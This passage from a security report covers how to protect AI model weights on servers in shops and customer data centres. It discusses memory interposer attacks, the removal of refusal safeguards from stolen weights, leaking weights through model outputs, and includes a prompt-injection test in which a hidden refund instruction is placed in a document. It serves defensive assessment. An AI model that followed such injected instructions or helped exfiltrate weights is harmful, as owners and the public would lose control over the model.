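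*SecDDR* (2022) is one proposal for restoring freshness at server scale. The processor and each memory module agree on a new secret key every time the machine starts, and each module has a certificate that proves its origin. They then scramble the check codes sent between them with constantly changing values, so an old code no longer matches. This design needs new processors and new memory modules, and somebody has to certify the modules. An attacker who only observes the memory traffic could still spot repeated data unless the encryption also varied with every write.

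Even with all three properties, an interposer would still see which addresses the processor uses. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes an attack on SGX that uses these addresses, and reports that other TEEs of the time also left them unencrypted. A model usually reads its weights in much the same order whatever the question, so the addresses probably reveal more about the model's structure than about the weights' values. A program that looks up customers' words in a table could leak more, because the addresses it reads depend on the words.

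The weights also sit in the GPU's own memory, where better encryption on the main processor can't protect them. According to *CloakLM* (2026), NVIDIA's confidential mode controls which software may read that memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because a GPU reads its weights constantly and encrypting them would slow every access too much. Naskar's speed estimate for the unbuilt Tessera circuit was more optimistic, but it came from a small Jetson computer whose memory is far slower than a data-centre GPU's. None of the 2025 interposer attacks touched GPU memory, and an attacker with a forged processor report doesn't need to.

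Chipmakers sometimes fix physical attacks that their threat models exclude. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD announced updates, dated 2 December 2025, for an attack that needs physical access and lets an intruder run code on the chip's security processor. AMD called the updates an extra layer of defence against something outside its threat model. AMD could fix the flaw with an update because it was in firmware. Memory encryption is part of the processor's circuitry, and Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change it with an update. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. A shop that installs a server this year will therefore probably have the same memory encryption until it replaces the processor.

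## Deciding which models may run at which sites, and accepting a site

A retailer has to decide what to run on the servers it has, without waiting for better hardware. It should consider the model first, because some models are worth nothing to a thief and others shouldn't be kept in a shop however good its locks are.

### Five questions, cheapest first

Looking up a licence takes minutes and surveying a site can take a day, so this order saves work.

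1. Can anyone already download the weights? If so, the site only has to protect its data, its credentials, the integrity of the model and the machine itself. If the company has trained a public model further, the new weights need their own answer.
2. What harm would follow if someone copied them? The owner might lose money, the weights might reveal personal records from the training data, or the copy might help someone hurt outsiders. A system card, in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks, helps with the last of these. The model's refusals are no protection, because a thief can retrain it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, note that researchers have removed such safeguards with relatively few training examples, without weakening the model's abilities.
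3. Which attacker would want this model enough to come for it? RAND's five capacities give a scale, and the answer depends more on the model than on the shop.
4. What do the site and the hardware offer against that attacker? Judge the weakest site that will hold a copy. Against a skilled attacker who can be alone with the server, confidential computing only buys time.
5. Does the work have to happen there? A slow or unreliable connection may require it, and so may a law on where data can go. Habit is not a good reason.

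A model's weights may go on site if plausible attackers can't get past the defences there, or if the owner could accept losing the weights. Otherwise they should stay elsewhere, and if the work has to be done on site, the site needs a different model.

### Ways to keep the weights off the site

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends storing weights on secure servers instead of local devices. A shop can still use the model by calling the cloud, by running a small public model and sending hard questions to the cloud, or by connecting to a server room that serves a whole region.

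These options add less delay than many people expect. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a data centre 1,000 km away adds at least 10 milliseconds to a round trip, and real networks may add several times that. A language model that writes 200 tokens at 50 tokens per second takes four seconds, so a 100-millisecond network delay is hardly noticeable. A camera that checks what a customer has just scanned has much less time, and sending a 300 KB photo over a 20 Mbit/s line takes 120 milliseconds before the model can start.

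The privacy risk is harder to measure, because a cloud call sends customers' words or pictures to another company. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), in *Securing Intelligence*, argue for air-gapped systems because of such concerns. Confidential computing can also reduce this risk in the cloud. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the Canadian developer Cohere uses it to hide customers' data from itself and from cloud providers. Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the model so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak anything.

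A connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If a mobile backup works 99% of the time and fails independently, both are down at the same time for about five minutes a year. A storm or power cut can disable both, so the real figure is higher.

| Option | Delay | Privacy | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud call | Small for text, awkward for video | Data goes to another company, though confidential computing can hide it from staff there | Stops with the connection |
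| Small local model, cloud for hard questions | None for most requests | Only the hard questions leave, and they may be the most sensitive | Weaker answers continue offline |
| Regional server room | Usually less than the cloud | Data can stay with the retailer | Stops with the connection, and one failure affects many shops |
| Weights in the shop | None | Data can stay in the building | Works offline for as long as the key lease allows |

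Small local models have become a more practical choice. PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* reports that Thinking Machines, PrismML and Sarvam each released, in the same week, a model that fits on a laptop or a single chip. A shop that uses such a model alongside a larger remote one has to test both, and someone has to decide which questions are hard enough to send to the remote model.

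A regional room suits a secret model better than a shop does. If four rooms serve 2,000 shops, each room can be about 500 times as likely to be breached as a single shop without raising the overall risk, and four rooms are few enough to guard properly. If one room fails, the other three each have to take on a third more work, so the chain has to pay for spare capacity.

In principle, homomorphic encryption could also let a computer run a model without ever decrypting it. Anthropic, in its paper with Pattern Labs, considers the technique too immature for AI inference at the required scale and speed.

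### A published vision model in 2,000 shops

Suppose a retail chain downloads a public image model and uses it to spot empty shelves. Copying the weights harms nobody, so the plausible attackers are burglars who want the hardware and hackers who want the camera footage or access to the tills.

The work could move to a data centre, since a minute's delay in reporting an empty shelf is acceptable. But if each shop has 20 cameras streaming at 4 Mbit/s, it needs 80 Mbit/s of constant upload, and the chain needs 160 Gbit/s. Sending one picture every few minutes would cut that sharply, but it would still put pictures of customers on the network. A local server can send head office a message that shelf 14 is empty and delete the picture.

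The model may run in every shop, even one with a poorly secured closet. It can run on a cheap Jetson board, because an attacker who reads the weights from the board's memory gets only a public file. The chain should spend its money on separate passwords for each shop, network segments, disk encryption and a signature check on the model file, and it should keep as few pictures as possible. A shop that fails its inspection has to fix these things, but the chain doesn't need to withdraw the model.

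The answer may change if the chain trains the model on its own pictures. A rival who copied the new weights would gain a slightly better shelf detector, which is a small loss for the chain. But if the chain also trained the model to recognise faces or known shoplifters, the weights could contain personal information, so the chain should keep them out of the closets.

### A proprietary language model in a back office

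In this example, a vendor installs its own language model on a GPU server behind a retailer's shop floor, and staff use it to answer questions about products and returns. NVIDIA says that with its confidential computing design, the model provider "retains exclusive control of model weights" on a customer's premises. The vendor can reasonably expect that to hold against the retailer's administrators, but not against someone who attaches a memory interposer to the server.

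The site probably won't reach SL3, so the vendor has to decide as if it could lose the weights. It can estimate the cost:

expected yearly loss = n × p × q × V

Here n is the number of sites, p is the yearly chance of an intrusion at each, q is the share of intruders who want the model and succeed in copying it, and V is what the owner loses when they do. With 2,000 shops and p at 0.1%, there are on average two intrusions a year. If V is $5 million and q is one in 200, the expected loss is $50,000 a year, or $25 per shop. A regional room might easily cost more than $50,000 a year.

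However, q rises with V, because a more valuable model attracts better thieves. If the model cost $78 million to train and one intruder in 20 succeeded, the expected loss would be $7.8 million a year, or $3,900 per shop, and the regional room would look cheap. These numbers are illustrative, and q is the hardest to estimate. A vendor that can't tell whether q is nearer one in 200 or one in 20 should calculate the expected loss for both and see whether its decision changes.

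The model may therefore run in the back office, but only if the vendor could survive a total loss, the room has a locked cabinet and an alarm that someone answers, and both the processor and the GPU run in confidential mode. The vendor should also run the key service and keep the list of enrolled servers. If any of these conditions fails, the model should move to a regional room. The vendor bears the loss while the retailer gets the faster answers, so the contract should state who pays for what.

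A retailer that trained the model itself can relax the rule about the key service, because it already trusts its own administrators with its secrets. It should worry more about what the weights could reveal, so it should remove customers' names and complaints from the training data before any copy of the model leaves head office.

### A frontier model with dangerous abilities

Some models could help people break into computer systems or make biological weapons. The formula doesn't work for these models because people who never signed the contract would suffer the harm. State intelligence agencies (RAND's OC4 and OC5) also become plausible attackers.

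Such a model should not run at any edge site, including a shop or back office, because none is likely to meet SL4 or SL5. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) describes confidential computing as one part of a system for protecting models with dangerous capabilities, so confidential computing can't replace the physical security of a data centre building. Shops that need such a model can send requests to one in a data centre.

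A customer's own data centre is a harder case, and developers have begun selling models to run there. On 2 December 2026 AWS announced that companies could run Anthropic's Claude models in their own data centres through its AI Factories service. The customer provides space and electricity, and AWS installs and runs the rest, according to Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026). Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, lists Opus, Sonnet and Haiku among the models offered, with Fable in a limited number of regions. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are coming to the same service, which goes further than OpenAI's arrangement with Dell.

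AWS promises "zero operator access" through Nitro v7, the newest version of its server design. This mainly addresses customers' concern that AWS or Anthropic might read their data. Nitro v7 was also one of the reasons Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environments, according to Infobae, which credits TechCrunch. In its own buildings, AWS also controls physical access to the servers, but an AI Factory is in the customer's building, where the customer's staff may be able to reach the machine.

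HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始* reports that the model and its automated safety checks run on site, while management and software updates still pass through an outside AWS region. The owner can use this link to keep some control over the software, but an attacker may also try to use it.

The early customers named in the announcement are a Turkish bank, a Brazilian legal technology company and the oil company Petrobras, which says it is only exploring the service. A bank's data centre may have guards and vetted staff, but for the most dangerous models, the model's owner should still approve each building separately, with an independent inspection against SL4 or SL5. The owner should refuse any customer that can't show evidence that its building meets the required level.

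### What developers' own rules require

Anthropic's rules cover outside sites in the most detail. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The security standard for the policy's third safety level, ASL-3, aims to prevent theft of the model weights. If a model ran in a partner's environment, Anthropic had to document how it would still meet that standard, even if the partner's safeguards were different. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Claude Opus 4 as the first model released under ASL-3.

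The duty to document is useful, but it does not specify which locks, guards or alarms to use. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has chapters on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, but no chapter or section heading about customers' sites. A customer planning a deployment at its own site should ask Anthropic which risk report covers it and whether an outside reviewer has examined that part.

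Gekker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models, and that OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI chips. OpenAI's call is a proposal for the industry and doesn't commit OpenAI to using the technology at any particular site. They also write that some safety policies require stronger security for models at ASL-4 and above, "possibly including confidential computing". Because of the word "possibly", a customer has little basis for insisting that a developer use it.

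None of these descriptions covers practical matters at a customer's site, such as who may open the rack, how quickly the customer must report a missing server, or who destroys the drives when the contract ends. *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (Boero, 2026) reports Amazon's statement that AI Factories meet Anthropic's security requirements. AWS also says it works with the owners of closed models to validate each model before offering it. A customer or regulator should ask to see Anthropic's requirements, because for now they are probably the nearest thing to a rule for securing the room that holds the servers.

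### How experts rank confidential computing

*AI Security Priorities* also asked experts how much the field should care about confidential computing. The team, led by Irregular and RAND, began with five interviews and a list of about 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met in a workshop, added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. The team converted those scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 and averaged them. Seven more experts scored the effort each project would take, and researchers counted the work already under way. They then calculated

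cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Developing secure confidential computing that is ready for everyday use ranked fourth in importance, with a score of 42.73, behind a national strategy to deter theft by other states, better sharing of threat information and rules for what AI agents may do. The experts disagreed about it less than about any other project in the published table. But its cost-effectiveness score, 0.02, was the lowest there. Dividing 42.73 by 0.02 gives about 2,100 for effort multiplied by the crowding term, so cost-effectiveness is low because the work is hard and many teams are already doing it.

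The ranking is fragile because a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. Confidential computing would get its average of 42.73, for example, if four of 11 experts gave it a 5 and seven gave it a 4. If one of those four had given it a 4 instead, the average would have been 34.5, and the project would have dropped from fourth place to tenth. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small and that recruiting through professional networks may have biased them. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and could profit from some of the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check for that.

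A high importance score means that experts want people to work on the technology, not that today's products can protect a server in a closet. Gekker and colleagues expect confidential computing to let owners run closed models on customers' servers, and even on edge equipment at internet providers, while keeping control of the weights. But they also write that TEEs weren't built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

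For such attackers, it proposes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside. The idea ranked eighth in importance. The device would need a chip that can do nothing except inference, and by the paper's estimate it is probably several years from production. Even then, a patient user could train an imitation of the model on its answers.

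### RAND's design at the other extreme

In 2024 RAND assumed that companies need their models online almost all the time, which makes the models hard to isolate, and judged that SL5 was out of reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) drops that assumption and so comes close to reversing the judgement. It proposes SL5 buildings that run already-trained models, and says people can build them today with proven technology.

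The design splits the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most sensitive components. A diode that carries questions in can't carry weights out, but answers still have to leave, and a spy could try to hide pieces of the weights in them. At about four bytes per token, a building that sends out 1,000 tokens a second would need almost eight years to leak 1 TB, even if every byte were stolen weights. At a million tokens a second, it would take under three days. Limiting output to a low rate would therefore greatly slow a theft, but a busy commercial service couldn't work within such a limit.

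RAND accepts limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, and recommends the buildings for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Comer and Young (2026) describe similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March presentation on defending an AI data centre against a state. They accept slow, intermittent service, allow no networking and keep as few people on site as possible. They also conclude that adding security measures to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". Comer works at RAND, and the slides appear to belong to the same line of work as the August design, though they don't name it.

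*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) suggests the same. It cites US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, for shielded enclosures and for equipment that leaks radio signals.

A shop needs the opposite of RAND's design in almost every respect, including instant answers, regular updates and staff walking in and out. The design is also still a proposal, and RAND recommends that others begin detailed design and prototyping. For someone assessing an ordinary site, it is useful as a warning that protecting a model from the most capable states means giving up most of what makes it convenient.

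### Accepting a site

Once a model and a site seem to match, the assessor has to check that the protections work. Gekker and colleagues want auditors to test what an organisation has installed as well as review its documents, and warn that audits can otherwise become a box-ticking exercise. Someone other than the installer should also test the protections. Testing with a model whose weights are worthless means that a failure won't expose valuable ones.

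Every site should pass these tests, including one that runs a public model.

| Item | Test | Evidence | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | A tester with a toolbox asks to see the server | Time, and the name of whoever opened the door | The tester gets in without a work order |
| Leavers | Enter the door code of someone who left last month | The lock's log | The door opens |
| Disk | Put a drive into another computer | Photograph of the screen | Any file is readable |
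| Start-up | Restart from an ordinary Linux USB stick | Screen, and head office's record | The stick starts the server, or head office sees nothing |
| Network | Try the server's login pages from a till socket and the guest Wi-Fi | List of addresses tried | Any page loads |
| Outbound traffic | Send a harmless file from the server to an outside address | Firewall log | The file arrives |
| Model file | Change one byte of the weights and reload them | Error message | The model loads |
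| Actions | Hide an instruction to approve a refund in a document the model reads | Log of the blocked request | The refund goes through |
| Updates | Compare installed versions with the current list of exploited flaws | Dated comparison | A flaw is older than the chain's limit |
| Outage | Unplug the connection during opening hours | Log entries that arrive afterwards | Essential work stops, or entries are missing |

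The test of actions matters when a model can do more than answer questions. Microsoft advises assuming that someone will slip hidden instructions to the model, and letting it only recommend actions. Separate software with fixed rules then decides which actions to allow, and a person must approve any that can't be undone.

A site that holds secret weights needs further tests. Microsoft suggests that, before releasing anything, the owner decide whether to trust the machine and whether to trust the files it will load. A named person also has to be responsible for each decision to release a key.

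| Item | Test | Evidence | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved software | Change one setting in the virtual machine and request the key | Refusal in the key service's log | The key service sends the key |
| Approved machine | Request the key from an identical server that isn't enrolled | Refusal in the same log | The key service sends the key |
| Old firmware | Request the key with a firmware version the owner has withdrawn | Refusal in the same log | The key service sends the key |
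| Administrator | Ask the site's own IT staff to find a marked sequence planted in the test weights | Their commands and results | They find it |
| Lease | Cut the connection and keep asking questions | Time of the last answer | The model answers after the lease has ended |
| Restart | Switch the server off and start it without a connection | Screen | The model loads |
| Case | Open the case without warning | Time until someone calls or arrives | Nobody reacts within the agreed time |
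| Repairs | Trace the last drive that left the building | Destruction certificate with its serial number | Nobody knows where it is |

The restart test applies only where the owner has decided that the server must fetch its key from outside. None of these tests shows whether the server can resist a memory interposer. The assessor should assume that it can't, and record this assumption beside the verdict.

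A large chain can inspect a sample of the shops that run a public model. If 5% of shops have a fault, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty shop, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Every site that holds secret weights needs its own inspection, and another after any change of server, key service or building.

The last test is a drill for a stolen server. Gekker and colleagues recommend exercises that simulate the theft of a model and show who has the authority to act. Only one senior manager at the chain and one at the model owner should know about the drill. On a Saturday evening, the assessor removes a server carrying test weights and leaves a spare so that the shop can trade on Sunday. The assessor notes when the server left, when someone noticed, when head office decided it was a theft, when head office cancelled the server's credentials and when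 it told the model owner.

Meanwhile, the assessor connects the server to the internet through a mobile phone and, every half hour, requests the weight key and tries to log in to the chain's other systems. The key service should refuse the first request, because the server has restarted without explanation and is connecting from an unfamiliar address. If the service sends the key, the site fails, even if staff respond quickly afterwards.

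A stolen server's credentials may keep working for a while, and the drill measures how long. If the server leaves at six in the evening, a manager notices at nine the next morning and head office cancels the credentials at 11, a thief would have had 17 hours to use them. The chain can shorten that time with an alert for missing servers that reaches someone even at weekends, or with credentials that expire sooner. The drill also fails if nobody can say what data was on the disk, or if the only person allowed to cancel access is on holiday. Afterwards, head office should wipe the server, enrol it again and time that too, since a real theft would leave the shop waiting for a replacement.
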